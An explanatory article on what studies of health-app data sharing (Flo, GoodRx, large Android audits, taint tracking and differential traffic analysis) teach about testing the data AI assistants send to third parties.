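# What health-app privacy studies teach about monitoring the data AI assistants send to third parties

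## How data leaves a health app and an AI assistant

Consumer health apps are phone apps and websites that people use to track periods, medicines, sleep, symptoms and similar matters. Many send part of what users enter to other companies, such as advertising networks and analytics firms. Researchers have tested these apps for more than a decade to find out what data they send and who receives it. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now receive similar information through conversations and connected medical records, and they also exchange data with outside companies. Whether the same tests will work on assistants depends largely on how the data leaves, and assistants can send data out in more ways than health apps can.

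### A pregnancy leaves a health app

A phone's operating system requires apps to get permission to read some kinds of data, such as location or contacts, but this doesn't protect what a user types into an app. Android classes the more intrusive permissions as "dangerous". *Data sharing practices of medicines related apps and the mobile ecosystem* (Grundy, Chiu and colleagues, 2019) counted an average of four requests for dangerous permissions per app in a sample of 24 medicine apps. But when a woman enters the week of her pregnancy into a period tracker, the app gets that information without asking the operating system for anything.

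Most apps also contain code that their developers did not write. To get crash reports, count users or confirm that an advertisement led to an install, a developer adds a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made package from the company that provides the service. An SDK that reports user activity for advertising or analytics is called a tracker. It runs inside the app and generally has the same permissions the user has granted the app.

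*In the Matter of Flo Health, Inc.*, a legal complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, describes one such case in detail. Flo is a period and pregnancy tracker with more than 100 million downloads. At various times between June 2016 and February 2019, it contained SDKs from Facebook, Google, AppsFlyer, Flurry and Fabric. Flo Health logged what users did in the app as events and gave each event a descriptive title. When a user entered the week of her pregnancy, the app logged "R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN". The SDKs sent this title to the companies that had supplied them, which could tell from it that the user was pregnant even without knowing the week.

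The title left in a network request, which is a message from the phone to a server. A request has an address, which names the server and can carry data of its own, and it usually has headers that describe the device and a body that holds the rest. Encryption stops someone on the same wi-fi network from reading the body. It makes no difference to the company at the other end. (Flo did not always manage even that much: in 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* intercepted unencrypted health information on its way from the app to Facebook.)

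An event title alone reveals only that somebody is pregnant. A persistent identifier, a value that stays the same over time, ties the title to a person by linking separate transmissions to one device or person. Flo's SDKs collected the phone's advertising or device identifier along with the titles. Any other app that sends the same identifier to the same company adds to the same profile. An email address also works as an identifier, even after hashing, which turns it into a fixed string of characters. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same address yields the same string on every site, so a company can still match it.

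Flo Health had accepted the recipients' standard terms, several of which let the recipient use the data for its own purposes. Facebook's and AppsFlyer's terms also prohibited customers from sending health data, and according to the FTC, Facebook did not know it was receiving any. Facebook got the information about the pregnancy because of how someone at Flo had named an event, and need not have sought it.

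Data about a prescription can reach a third party without passing through the customer's phone. GoodRx, a US company that offers discounts on medicines, learned of purchases partly from pharmacy benefit managers, the firms that process drug claims, according to the FTC, which took action against the company. GoodRx sent some data through trackers, much as Flo had, with event names such as "Drug Name", according to the law firm ZwillGen. Axios' *GoodRx fined $1.5M for sharing health data with Facebook and Google* (2023) also recounts the FTC's allegation that in August 2019 GoodRx compiled lists of people who had bought medicines for heart disease and high blood pressure, then uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising identifiers to Facebook. This is called server-side forwarding. The company sends the data from its own computers, so someone monitoring the customer's phone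 can't see the transfer.

Flo Health and GoodRx are first parties, the services the user is dealing with. Facebook is a third party, a company with a different owner. Jazlan and colleagues also distinguish platform parties, which have the same owner as the first party but a different domain (the registered name in a web address). Google Analytics, for instance, is a platform party when Google's chatbot Gemini contacts it and a third party when Flo's app does. Grundy and colleagues add the fourth party, a company that may receive the data from a third party. Researchers can't identify fourth parties from traffic captured on the phone, because that traffic ends at the third party.

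### The same pregnancy in an AI assistant

An assistant consists of a language model, which usually runs on the provider's servers, and an ordinary app or website through which people use it. The model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so for each reply the provider's software assembles a context, which is everything the model receives: the conversation so far, the provider's instructions, any files, and stored memories. The user has asked the assistant to keep some of these memories, and the provider's system infers others from past chats.

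Memory carries facts from one conversation to another. If a woman mentions in March that she is pregnant and asks for a restaurant in June, the pregnancy may be part of the context the model uses to pick one. This is often what she wants, but it also means the model could include the fact in whatever it writes next, to anyone. Removing the fact takes some care, since OpenAI warns that deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a memory created from it.

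The model can also call outside services, known as plug-ins. Providers have called these Actions, apps, connectors or MCP servers (after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections), and OpenAI's *App guidelines* currently use "plugin". To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in its fields, such as a date or a search term. Software sends the request to the service and adds the answer to the model's context.

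From there, information about the pregnancy can reach third parties by four routes: trackers in the website or app, tool calls to plug-ins, addresses and messages that the model writes, and forwarding from the provider's servers.

Trackers work the same way on a chat service as on any other site, but the page they run on contains the conversation. A session-replay service, which records what a page displays for later playback, will record the user's question and the reply unless the provider masks them. Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chat services, and on three of them a session-replay service received the words. Some chat services also put a keyword from the prompt into the page title, which advertising and customer-support tools routinely collect. Data sent to a chat service's own domain may also reach third parties. On ChatGPT, the same researchers saw requests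 to ChatGPT's own domain with fields from Datadog and Statsig, two analytics products.

Tool calls differ from all of this because a model writes their contents. A user can name the plug-in she wants, or ChatGPT can suggest one that seems relevant, such as the property site Zillow in OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT*. When the assistant uses a plug-in, it may send relevant parts of the conversation, and relevant memories if the user has memory switched on, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. "Relevant" can be read narrowly or broadly. If the user asks a booking plug-in for a table, the model may send only a time and a party size, or it may add that one guest is pregnant and cannot eat raw fish.

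Data can leave through a web address, which is easy to overlook. The part of the address after the server's name can hold any text, and opening the address sends that text to whoever runs the server. The chat service Genspark loaded a Google map by putting the user's whole question, "pregnancy test near me", in the map's address, which sent the question to Google. The server receives the text whether page code or a model writes the address. Web searches can send data out in a similar way. In late 2025, OpenAI's *Apps in ChatGPT and the Apps SDK* told users that ChatGPT could use information from connected apps when it wrote search queries. A blood-test value from a medical record could then appear, reworded, in a query to a search engine, even if the record itself was never sent.

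Data can also leave an AI assistant in messages to people. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT sending a training plan based on a user's health data to the user's running partner. Such a message passes through a plug-in, so the two routes overlap, but the recipient who matters is the running partner, not the mail company. OpenAI says that extra safeguards check whether the sharing matches the request, and that ChatGPT may ask for confirmation first.

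The provider can also forward a conversation without using a model or a tracker, because the conversation is already on its servers. GoodRx passed on its lists in the same way. Some services are built to forward conversations. OpenRouter offers many companies' models through one interface and sends each question on to them. Duck.ai does the same after removing the user's IP address.

A tester can observe some of these routes much more easily than others. Trackers run in the browser, so their requests pass through the tester's own machine. Tool calls usually go straight from the provider's servers to the plug-in's, so a tester sees the contents only if the provider displays them or the tester runs the plug-in. A tester cannot observe forwarding, and learns of it only if someone inside the company or a recipient discloses it.

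### What counts as a leak

A transfer of data to an outsider is not always a leak. A pharmacy, for example, cannot fill a prescription without learning the name of the drug. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a theory of privacy, contextual integrity, around this point. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) argues that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information, and that flow is not wrong in itself. A flow is appropriate when it follows the norms of the social setting where it takes place. For example, the textbook *Bit by Bit* points out in its section *Privacy* that many patients would not mind if their doctor shared their records with another doctor, but would mind very much if the doctor sold them to a marketing company.

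A norm of this kind has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition of transfer, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Conditions include consent, the most familiar, as well as others such as confidentiality, sale and legal duty. A description that omits any of the five parameters is ambiguous. For example, "The app shares drug names" could describe a pharmacy order or a marketing list.

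Under such norms, a leak is a transmission of personal data to a recipient, or for a purpose, that the user had no good reason to expect in that setting. Good reason depends on what is appropriate there, so the sale of a user's data can be a leak even if she suspected the app was selling it. Disclosing the sale in a privacy policy does not make it appropriate either, since Nissenbaum rejects the view that notice and a chance to refuse are enough. Including purpose goes slightly beyond the five parameters. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded, because a company can obtain data by taking over another company even where rules would have restricted or forbidden a transfer between the two.

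Three cases put the definition to work. In each, the user has told the assistant about her health or connected her records.

| | Pharmacy plug-in | Analytics firm | Calendar plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Assistant, at the user's request | Tracker in the chat page | Assistant, at the user's request |
| Recipient | Pharmacy | Analytics firm | Calendar company |
| Subject | The user | The user | The user |
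| Type of information | Drug name | Drug name | Appointment time and diagnosis |
| Condition of transfer | To fill the order | Whatever the firm's terms allow | To make the entry |
| Leak? | No | Yes | Yes, as to the diagnosis |

The verdict on the pharmacy covers only one transfer. If the pharmacy later sells its order list to an advertiser, that sale is a separate flow with a new recipient and condition, so it needs its own verdict.

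When the drug name goes to the analytics firm, the information and the patient are the same as before, but the recipient and the condition of transfer have changed. Grundy and colleagues separate infrastructure companies, which store or process data for a developer as their client, from companies that analyse and commercialise it. Flurry, one of the analytics services in their study, obtained from developers the right to use the aggregated characteristics and activities of app users "for any purpose". Sending the drug name to a hosting company that only stores it for the pharmacy is not a leak, yet the two network requests may look alike. Captured traffic can show who received the data and what type it was, but the condition of transfer is in a contract.

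The calendar case has no close counterpart in a conventional health app, where the developer decides in advance what goes into each field. Suppose a user asks the assistant to block out Thursday afternoon for a hospital visit, and the model, with her records in its context, writes "follow-up for gestational diabetes" in the description. She chose the recipient and asked for the entry, but the entry did not need her diagnosis. If she had asked for a note of what the visit was about, sending the same text to the same company would have been fine, so nobody can judge the transmission without also seeing her request. Rules for plug-in makers do not easily cover this case. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* requires developers to request only the information that their apps need, but a calendar does need a description field, and the developer did nothing improper by offering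 one.

The definition leaves two difficulties. The first is that recipients can infer more than they are sent. A drug name often reveals the illness, and Nissenbaum asks whether norms that govern the lower-order data are enough to cover what a recipient can derive from it. In her view, bare signals such as mouse clicks or coordinates are worse, because they seem to have no meaning and so no norms govern them. The second is that people have had little time to form expectations about what an assistant may tell a booking service. For new practices in general, Nissenbaum holds that an evaluator without a precedent can still map the five parameters and then weigh the interests of those affected, wider ethical values and the purposes of the setting. In medicine this gives a fairly firm result, since patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away. The result is less firm for the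 restaurant and the raw fish, where reasonable users would probably disagree.

### Health records and advertising in 2026

In January 2026 more than 40 million people a day were already consulting ChatGPT about their health, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). That year OpenAI began letting users connect their medical records, first in a separate health space for a limited group. The company b.well provided the link to the records, as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* explained. On July 23 OpenAI began a general release to adults in the United States, who could then connect hospital records and Apple Health, the iPhone's store of fitness and medical data. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) covered the release the same week.

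The July version also dropped the separation. OpenAI had found that more than 70% of testers' health-related conversations took place outside the health space, so it let ChatGPT use the connected data in any conversation, with the user's permission. This brings medical records into the context of chats about restaurants and weekend plans, where other plug-ins are also active. At launch, ChatGPT asked before each use of the records unless the user chose otherwise. Since September, new connections follow the user's general plug-in setting, which starts at "Allow low-risk actions", according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. That default probably lets the model read records without a prompt, since its place in the menu suggests it is more permissive than "Always ask" and "Allow read actions".

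ChatGPT also began showing advertisements during the same months. OpenAI started a US test on February 9 among adults on its free and cheapest plans, and by August 11 it had launched advertisements in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Hospitals are among the intended customers. In November, the marketing company WebMD Ignite introduced a ChatGPT advertising service for US health systems (Pennic, *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems*, 2026).

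OpenAI promises not to use connected health records, or conversations that draw on them, to target advertisements. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, no advertisement appears near a conversation about personal health, and advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks. But past chats and memories can influence which advertisements users see if they leave personalisation on, and a conversation that uses health records can create memories. OpenAI does not say in either help page whether its promise about the conversation also covers memories made from it. Choosing an advertisement inside OpenAI's own systems sends no data to anyone else, so it is not in itself a leak. If the targeting were narrow enough, however, the advertiser could learn from a click what the person had been discussing. OpenAI does mention guardrails against narrow targeting.

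An outsider cannot confirm most of these promises by looking at a phone or a browser, just as Flo's users could not before anyone captured the app's traffic. Applying the same methods to an AI assistant raises two questions, whether testers can detect leaks and whether they can put a bound on how far the leaks extend. One captured transmission is enough to detect a leak, but a bound must also cover which data could have gone to whom in the transmissions nobody captured. In Flo, the pregnancy event followed a fixed code path, which sends the same kind of data to the same place whenever the same conditions hold, so a test on one phone supported a conclusion about millions. Trackers on a chat page mostly behave the same way. A tool call may not, because the model composes it afresh each time, so a calendar entry that omits the diagnosis in one test may include it in the next.

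## Reading permissions and code to see what health apps could send

An audit of a health app usually begins before anyone runs the app. The auditor lists the data the app can access on the phone and the companies whose code it contains. The app could send any of that data off the phone, but the list alone does not show what it actually sends.

### Permissions and the code that shares them

Every Android app includes a manifest, a file in which the developer must declare the permissions the app needs. Google's *Permissions on Android* describes several types. The system grants normal permissions, which pose very little risk to privacy, when the user installs the app. Since Android 6.0, apps have had to request dangerous permissions, also called runtime permissions, while running, and the user can refuse the request. A few special permissions cover particularly powerful operations, such as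 drawing over other apps.

Android does not check whether an app needs the permissions it requests. Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019) point out in *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* that developers can request more than they need, and that users have to decide whether a request is reasonable.

Android gives each app a separate user ID and isolates it from other apps. An SDK runs inside the app with the developer's own code, so it shares the app's permissions. When the SDK requests the phone's location, Android checks whether the app has permission. An SDK may also need additional permissions, which the developer who includes it has to request. An auditor who finds a location permission in a pill reminder therefore has to read the code to learn which part of the app needs it.

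A list of permissions leaves out whatever users type, and it doesn't show who receives the data. An app needs the same permission to read contacts whether it keeps them on the phone or sends them to an advertiser. For an AI assistant, the list has to cover the memories, files and connected accounts that can enter the model's context, as well as the app's phone permissions. Plug-ins have their own permissions, which work differently from Android's.

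### Identifiers that link records from separate apps

Some permissions control access to persistent identifiers. The IMEI (international mobile equipment identity) is a number that identifies a phone to mobile networks, which use it for purposes such as blocking stolen phones. Changing it is very difficult, and illegal in some places. The MAC (media access control) address identifies the hardware that connects a phone to a network, such as its wi-fi chip, and a factory reset does not change it.

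The advertising ID was designed to give users more control. Google's *Advertising ID* describes it as an identifier for advertising that users can reset or delete. It is provided by Google Play services, the background software on most Android phones. For most other purposes, Google's *Best practices for unique identifiers* recommends an identifier that only one app can see, such as a Firebase installation ID.

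| Identifier | What it identifies | Can the user change it? | Who can read it under current Android rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMEI | The phone | Not in practice | The default texting app and a few others with special rights |
| MAC address | The phone's network hardware | No | System apps |
| Advertising ID | The phone, for advertising | Yes, by resetting or deleting it | Any app, though newer ones must declare a permission |
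| Firebase installation ID | One installation of one app | Yes, by reinstalling the app | That app alone |

An identifier lets a company join records from different apps. Suppose a period tracker sends an analytics firm a user's advertising ID and the fact that her period is late, and a shopping app sends the same firm the same ID and a record that she bought folic acid. The firm can link the two facts without knowing who she is. If either app also sends her email address, the firm knows that the facts are about her.

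Resetting the advertising ID should break the link, because later transmissions carry a new value, unless the apps also send the IMEI. In that case, the firm can connect the old and new advertising IDs because both appear with the same IMEI. Google forbids developers to connect the advertising ID to a hardware identifier, or to use other data to link the old and new IDs without the user's consent. Developers can break this rule by accident. In an example from Google's identifier guide, one table holds advertising IDs and another holds names, and both record the phone's model and the time of an event. If such events are rare enough, the developer can match an ID to a name using only the model and time.

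Hashing a hardware identifier does little to protect it. According to Reardon and colleagues, there are few enough possible MAC addresses that an ordinary computer can hash all of them in minutes. Anyone with the resulting list can then look up a hash to find the original address.

### Apps that got data without permission

Reardon and colleagues investigated whether apps could get identifiers and locations that Android was supposed to keep from them. They downloaded 252,864 versions of 88,113 apps of all kinds from the US Google Play store and ran them on phones with a modified Android that logged what each app read and sent. A program tapped and swiped at random in each version for ten minutes. The researchers then searched the traffic for protected data sent by apps that had no permission to read it. They took apart some of these apps to learn how they had obtained the data, and searched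 the code of all the others for the same technique.

| Data | Apps seen obtaining it without permission | Apps containing code for the same technique |
|---|---|---|
| IMEI | 13 | 159 |
| Phone's MAC address | 42 | 12,408 |
| Wi-fi router's MAC address | 5 | 355 |
| Location from GPS | 1 | 1 |

A router's MAC address matters because companies keep maps of where routers are, so the address reveals roughly where the phone is.

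In the IMEI cases, SDKs from two Chinese companies, Baidu and Salmonads, used apps that had permission to read the number to store it where apps without permission could find it. One of the apps that sent the number to Baidu without permission was Disney's guide to its Hong Kong park, which used Baidu's maps. In the only GPS case, the photo service Shutterfly sent the locations stored in users' pictures to its own server. Reardon and colleagues acknowledge that Shutterfly may not have been trying to learn where its users were.

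The right-hand column overstates the problem, because all but 748 of the 12,408 apps with code for obtaining the phone's MAC address had the relevant permission and so did not need a workaround. Traffic could also mislead the researchers. They saw 70 apps that lacked a location permission send location data, but in most cases an advertising service had put the location into an ad's link, probably after estimating it from the phone's internet address.

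### What Google and Apple changed

Google paid Reardon and colleagues a reward for reporting the techniques. Android 10 then let only apps with special rights read the IMEI and serial numbers, and this limit also covered apps written for older versions of Android. According to the Android Open Source Project, phones with Android 10 use a different random MAC address for each wi-fi network by default. Android 11 blocked more of the ways ordinary apps could read the real MAC address.

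Google later changed the advertising ID so that when a user deletes it, any app that requests it receives a string of zeros. This began on newer phones in late 2021 and reached all devices with Google Play from April 2022. Apps written for Android 13 or later must also declare a permission to use the ID, but it is a normal permission, so the user gets no prompt. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to get users' permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. If a user refuses, the app cannot read the iPhone's advertising identifier.

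By 2026 these rules had blocked the official ways of reading the hardware identifiers, but a rule in Google's documentation is weak evidence of what apps can do. Google says ordinary apps have been unable to read the MAC address since Android 6, yet Reardon and colleagues' test phones ran Android 6.0.1 and 42 apps still obtained it. Google's identifier guide includes no measurements of how well the later restrictions work.

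Android can give an app zeros instead of an advertising identifier, but it can't stop two companies from comparing email addresses on their own servers. Google bans developers from linking a reset identifier to the old one, but the ban depends on their obeying it. These limits probably protect users of AI assistants even less, because many people sign in to an assistant, and their account identifies them on every device, even without an advertising identifier.

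### An audit of nearly every health app on Google Play

Tangari, Ikram and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile health and privacy*, looked for personal data in both the code and the traffic of health apps. They used static analysis, which means reading a program's code to see what it could do, and dynamic analysis, which means running the program to see what it does. Other researchers had applied these methods to much smaller groups of health apps, while Tangari and colleagues tried to cover nearly every one available on Google Play in Australia.

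Google Play has no complete list of its apps, so the researchers wrote a program that started from the top 100 medical and fitness apps and followed Google's suggestions of similar ones. In October and November 2019 it searched more than 1.7 million apps and found 8,074 medical apps and 12,917 health and fitness apps, 20,991 in total. The team downloaded the 15,893 that were free and available in Australia. The paid apps it left out might well behave differently because they have another source of income.

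For the static analysis, the researchers decoded each app into something close to its original form. They searched it for 338 known third-party libraries and for the Android functions that retrieve personal data, such as the one that returns the user's phone number. They did not count functions that needed a permission the app lacked.

For the dynamic analysis, the researchers connected a phone to the internet through a computer that intercepted everything the phone sent. Software operated each app for 180 seconds, performing about 35 actions, such as opening a menu or pressing a button. A machine-learning classifier then searched the traffic for device identifiers, names, email addresses, passwords and locations.

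The code of 88% of the apps could potentially collect user data. Only 616 apps, or 3.9%, sent any during the test, in 3,148 separate transmissions. (The article gives the 88% as 18,472 apps, which is more than the team downloaded. The researchers probably applied the percentage to all 20,991 apps, and 88% of the downloaded ones would be about 14,000.)

The published article also counts 65,068 data collection operations in the code, about four per app, but gives a total of 61,920 when it divides them by recipient. The difference is exactly 3,148, so the larger number probably includes the transmissions. The figure for MAC addresses is less reliable. Tangari and colleagues report that 67% of apps contained code to collect them, but in the draft they submitted to the journal, *Analysing Privacy Issues of Android Mobile Health and Medical Applications* (2020), the same 67% refers to an identifier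 for the mobile carrier. The figures for email addresses (33%) and the location of the nearest phone mast (25%) are the same in both versions.

Most of the collection was for other companies. Third-party libraries performed 87.5% of the collection operations in the code, and third-party servers received 55.8% of the transmissions. The researchers identified 665 third parties, but the top 50 accounted for 68% of the activity. Google was the most common. Its advertising and analytics libraries were in 45% of medical apps and almost half of health and fitness apps.

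The apps sent 23% of the transmissions without encryption. Some 28% of the apps had no privacy policy, and only 47% of transmissions complied with the app's policy. McKeon reported in *What Data Privacy Risks Are Associated with Mobile Health Apps?* that at least 25% violated it. The rest presumably came from apps without a policy. The actual number of violations may be lower, because the second classifier, which read the policies, found only 77% of the disclosures in validation and so could have missed disclosures that some apps had made.

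About 63% of health apps contained at least one third-party library, compared with 94% of 8,468 apps for purposes such as communication and productivity. Advertising traffic appeared in 5.3% of health apps and 18% of the comparison group. *Health apps are designed to track and share* (Grundy, Jibb and colleagues, 2021), an editorial that accompanied the study, suggests that developers may be responding to what users expect of a health app. Popularity could also explain the difference, because a developer with few users has less to gain from advertising. Only 3% of the health apps had at least a million downloads, compared with about 48% of the comparison apps.

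### Why 88% and 3.9% can both be right

Out of every 1,000 health apps, then, about 880 had code that could collect personal data, and about 39 sent some while the researchers watched. The first figure doesn't show that nearly all health apps collect personal data, nor does the second show that hardly any send it.

Static analysis counts data flows that may never happen. A developer who adds a library for one feature usually gets all its other functions too, and the app may never use them. Even when the code runs, the data may stay on the phone. A fitness app can read the user's location to measure a jog without sending it anywhere. Tangari and colleagues therefore describe what they found in the code as a superset of what the apps collect.

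Dynamic analysis misses flows that the tester did not trigger. Software that presses 35 buttons in three minutes is unlikely to enter plausible pregnancy details, pair a blood-pressure monitor or reopen the app the next day. The classifier also searched for identifiers, contact details, passwords and locations rather than symptoms. It would have missed an event title like Flo's unless it recognised one of those types of data in the same traffic.

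For these reasons, Tangari and colleagues treat 3.9% as a lower bound. The true figure may be much higher, because Grundy, Jibb and colleagues note that smaller studies found far more sharing when testers fully explored the apps' functions.

The true figure could also be higher than 88%. A static search can miss code that developers have disguised, and it misses code that an app loads only while running. Reardon and colleagues cite research in which around 30% of apps loaded some code this way. Tangari and colleagues' search would also have missed many of the workarounds that Reardon and colleagues found, because it ignored functions that the app had no permission to use.

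The methods work better together. Reardon and colleagues started with traffic, which proved that protected data had left the phone, and then used the code to find out how many other apps could do the same. An auditor can also start with the code, find a suspicious function, and then use the app in a way that should trigger it.

Reading code to see what could be sent is harder with an AI assistant. An auditor can decode the assistant's phone app, find its trackers and perhaps list the plug-ins it can call. But the assistant's code contains only a general instruction to send what the model has written, whereas Flo's code named the pregnancy event. A cautious auditor would have to assume that anything in the context could go to any plug-in the model can call. That is a good reason to connect fewer accounts, but it doesn't show how often leaks will happen.

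### Following marked data through a running app

Intercepting traffic shows what leaves the phone, but the data can be hard to recognise because apps compress, encrypt or scramble it before sending it. Reardon and colleagues found SDKs that encoded data and then reversed the result, and others that applied the same encoding several times. Each time they discovered a new method, they added it to their tools and analysed all the traffic again.

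Taint tracking gets around this by marking the data at its source. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) brought the technique to smartphones with a modified version of Android that could follow several kinds of sensitive data at once. When an app reads the phone's location, the system attaches a label to the value. If the app copies the location into a message, the message gets the label too, and keeps it when the app encodes the message. When labelled data reaches the network, the system can report the kind of data, the app sending it and the destination.

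The system could do this while people used their phones because Android apps then ran inside a virtual machine, software that carried out each app's instructions and could pass the labels along at the same time. TaintDroid slowed a test of processor speed by 14%, but the researchers considered the effect on ordinary apps negligible. In 2010, they tried it on 30 popular apps and found that 20 potentially misused private information. Their later article, also titled *TaintDroid*, reported a similar proportion when they repeated the test in 2012. These were only potential misuses because a label shows that a location went to an advertising server but not whether the user had agreed to it.

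Taint tracking is dynamic analysis, so it detects only what happens while the app is running. It can also miss information that an app passes on without copying it. Suppose an app sends 1 if the user is pregnant and 0 if she is not. The recipient learns whether she is pregnant, but neither number comes from the pregnancy record, so a tracker that follows only copies and calculations will not label it. A tracker can label everything that depends on such a condition, but then it soon raises false alarms.

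Language models routinely have this problem. Once a medical record is in the context, it can influence any word the model writes, even if the model copies nothing from it. A system that labels all the output as medical data will label even a restaurant booking for two, while one that labels only exact copies will miss a note, based on the record, telling the restaurant that one guest cannot eat raw fish. Engineers who build information-flow control for assistants therefore have to decide how far a label should spread.

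## Capturing traffic to see what health apps did send

An app's code shows what the app could send, but not whether it does. To find out, a tester routes the phone's internet connection through a computer, uses the app as a patient might, and reads the messages that pass. Apps encrypt most of these messages, so the tester has to decrypt them and, for some apps, also uncover personal data disguised inside them.

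### Decrypting an app's messages

Most apps now use HTTPS, which hides everything in a message except the name of the server it is going to. To read the messages, the tester impersonates the server. When an app opens a connection, the server presents a certificate, a file that identifies it, and the app accepts the certificate if an authority on the phone's list has signed it. The tester adds her own authority to the list. When the app tries to reach Facebook, the tester's computer replies with a new certificate in Facebook's name, signed by her authority. The app encrypts its message for that computer, which decrypts the message, keeps a copy, re-encrypts it and sends it on to Facebook.

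Security engineers call this a man-in-the-middle attack, although here the tester intercepts traffic from her own phone. She doesn't have to change the app or the server, so the traffic should be the same as any other user's.

Certificate pinning blocks the attack because the app ignores the phone's list of trusted certificate authorities and accepts only a certificate that its developer has specified. Huckvale, Prieto and colleagues (2015), in *Unaddressed privacy risks in accredited health and wellness apps*, expected to meet pinning when they began testing in 2013, but found it only in some of the operating systems' own traffic. Pinning is a much bigger obstacle now. Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What's On Your Mind?*, tried to decrypt the traffic of 20 mental health apps and succeeded with eight, after rebuilding the apps to trust their certificate authority. One of the other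 12, Wysa, stops running if it detects a common tool for getting round pinning.

For those 12 apps the researchers could record only the names of the servers, so they could tell that an app had contacted Facebook but not what it had sent. By contrast, *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (2026) covers Android apps of all kinds that use a common standard for advertising consent, and it reports that only 11 of 561 apps crashed or could not have their pinning removed. Mental health apps may have better defences. Pinning also protects users from real attackers, so an app that is hard to audit may be safer in other ways.

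### Finding data that a keyword search misses

Once the messages are readable, the tester can search them for the email address or drug name she typed in. This fails if the app changed the data before sending it. For example, Base64, a common way of writing any data as plain characters, turns "metformin" into "bWV0Zm9ybWlu". The tester can also search for that string and for standard hashes of the word, but a developer can combine several such transformations in an order she wouldn't guess.

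*Obfuscation-Resilient Privacy Leak Detection for Mobile Apps Through Differential Analysis* (Continella, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2017) describes an example from InMobi, an advertising company whose code many apps contain. Before sending an identifier called the Android ID, the code hashed it, mixed the hash with a random number, then encoded and encrypted the result. It also sent the random number so that InMobi could undo the mixing. Because that number changed each time, the same phone produced a different string in every message, so searching the traffic for a list of known terms could not have found the identifier.

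The researchers' own tool, Agrigento, uses differential analysis. The tester changes one fact about the user or the phone and checks whether the traffic changes too. This works even if she can't read the traffic.

Suppose a pill reminder app sends a message to an advertising company whenever the user adds a medicine. A tester enters metformin, a diabetes drug, in three separate runs. She then changes only the drug and runs the app again.

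| Run | Drug entered | Time | Session | Field "u" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Metformin | 09:14:02 | 7f31 | c81e0a |
| 2 | Metformin | 09:31:40 | 02bd | c81e0a |
| 3 | Metformin | 09:50:17 | e9a4 | c81e0a |
| 4 | Insulin | 10:08:33 | 51c7 | 4d90f2 |

A search for "metformin" or its standard hashes finds nothing, because the app adds a secret word to the drug's name before hashing it. The time and session fields change in every run, so their change in run 4 doesn't show that they depend on the drug. Field "u" changed only when the drug did, so it very probably depends on the drug. The tester can't decode it, but a company that knows the secret word can, by computing the hash for every drug on the market.

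The tester needs the repeated runs because, with only one metformin run, she would have seen all three fields change in the next run and could not have told which one contained the drug's name.

Real traffic varies in many more ways. In 15 apps, Continella and colleagues found variation caused by random identifiers, readings of free memory, server-assigned values, randomness from encryption, and loading times that changed what an app did next. Their tool, Agrigento, removes much of this variation by giving the app the same clock times and random numbers in every run and recording what the app encrypts with Android's own functions. It treats any difference it still can't explain as a possible leak. In one experiment without these controls, traffic from 82% of apps varied unpredictably, and extra runs did not solve the problem.

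The researchers also compared Agrigento with ReCon, a tool that recognises leaks by the structure of a message, on the same recorded traffic. ReCon flagged 229 apps, and Agrigento flagged all of those and 49 more. The researchers examined the additional 49 and confirmed leaks in 32, classed five as false alarms and could not determine whether the remaining 12 leaked data.

Differential analysis can also catch the 1 or 0 for pregnancy that simple taint tracking misses, because the digit changes when the tester changes the answer. But she can miss a leak if the original and replacement inputs produce the same data. For example, if the pill reminder sent only a code for "diabetes drug", the code would stay the same when she replaced metformin with insulin.

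### How Grundy and colleagues tested 24 medicine apps

Grundy and colleagues used Agrigento for their study in the *BMJ*. Each week in October and November 2017, a program collected details of the 100 top-ranked free and paid medical apps from Google Play in four countries. The researchers also looked for apps that pharmacists and health organisations had recommended. One researcher screened 821 app names and discarded those unrelated to medicines. Two researchers then read the store descriptions of the remaining 67 and chose 24. Each app had to take input from the user and either request a dangerous permission or say that it collected or shared user data.

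The researchers wrote profiles of four fictional users (a doctor, a pharmacist and two consumers) and randomly assigned one to each app. Then they logged in on a Google Pixel phone, pressed every button, adjusted every setting and entered the fictional user's details. They bought subscriptions for apps that required them.

The researchers ran each app 14 times with the same profile to establish a baseline. They then changed one item in the profile, such as the user's location, ran the app again and looked for any differences from the baseline. They did this for each of 28 types of data, including birthday, email address and time zone, for a total of 42 runs per app. Finally, they used public registers of internet domains and addresses to find out who owned the servers that had received the data.

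Seventeen of the 24 apps sent user data during these runs. Two others sent none, but their developers disclosed data sharing in privacy policies after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. That brought the total number of apps sharing data to 19, or 79%. The researchers identified 55 recipients from the traffic and the policies, belonging to 46 parent companies. Thirty-seven of them analysed or commercialised user data, and the other 18 recipients provided infrastructure such as storage.

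The apps most often sent the phone's name, its operating system version, the user's browsing behaviour and an email address. A few sent more sensitive information, such as a list of the user's drugs. The researchers detected 104 transmissions, counting each type of data once per app. Only six of these, from three apps, were unencrypted.

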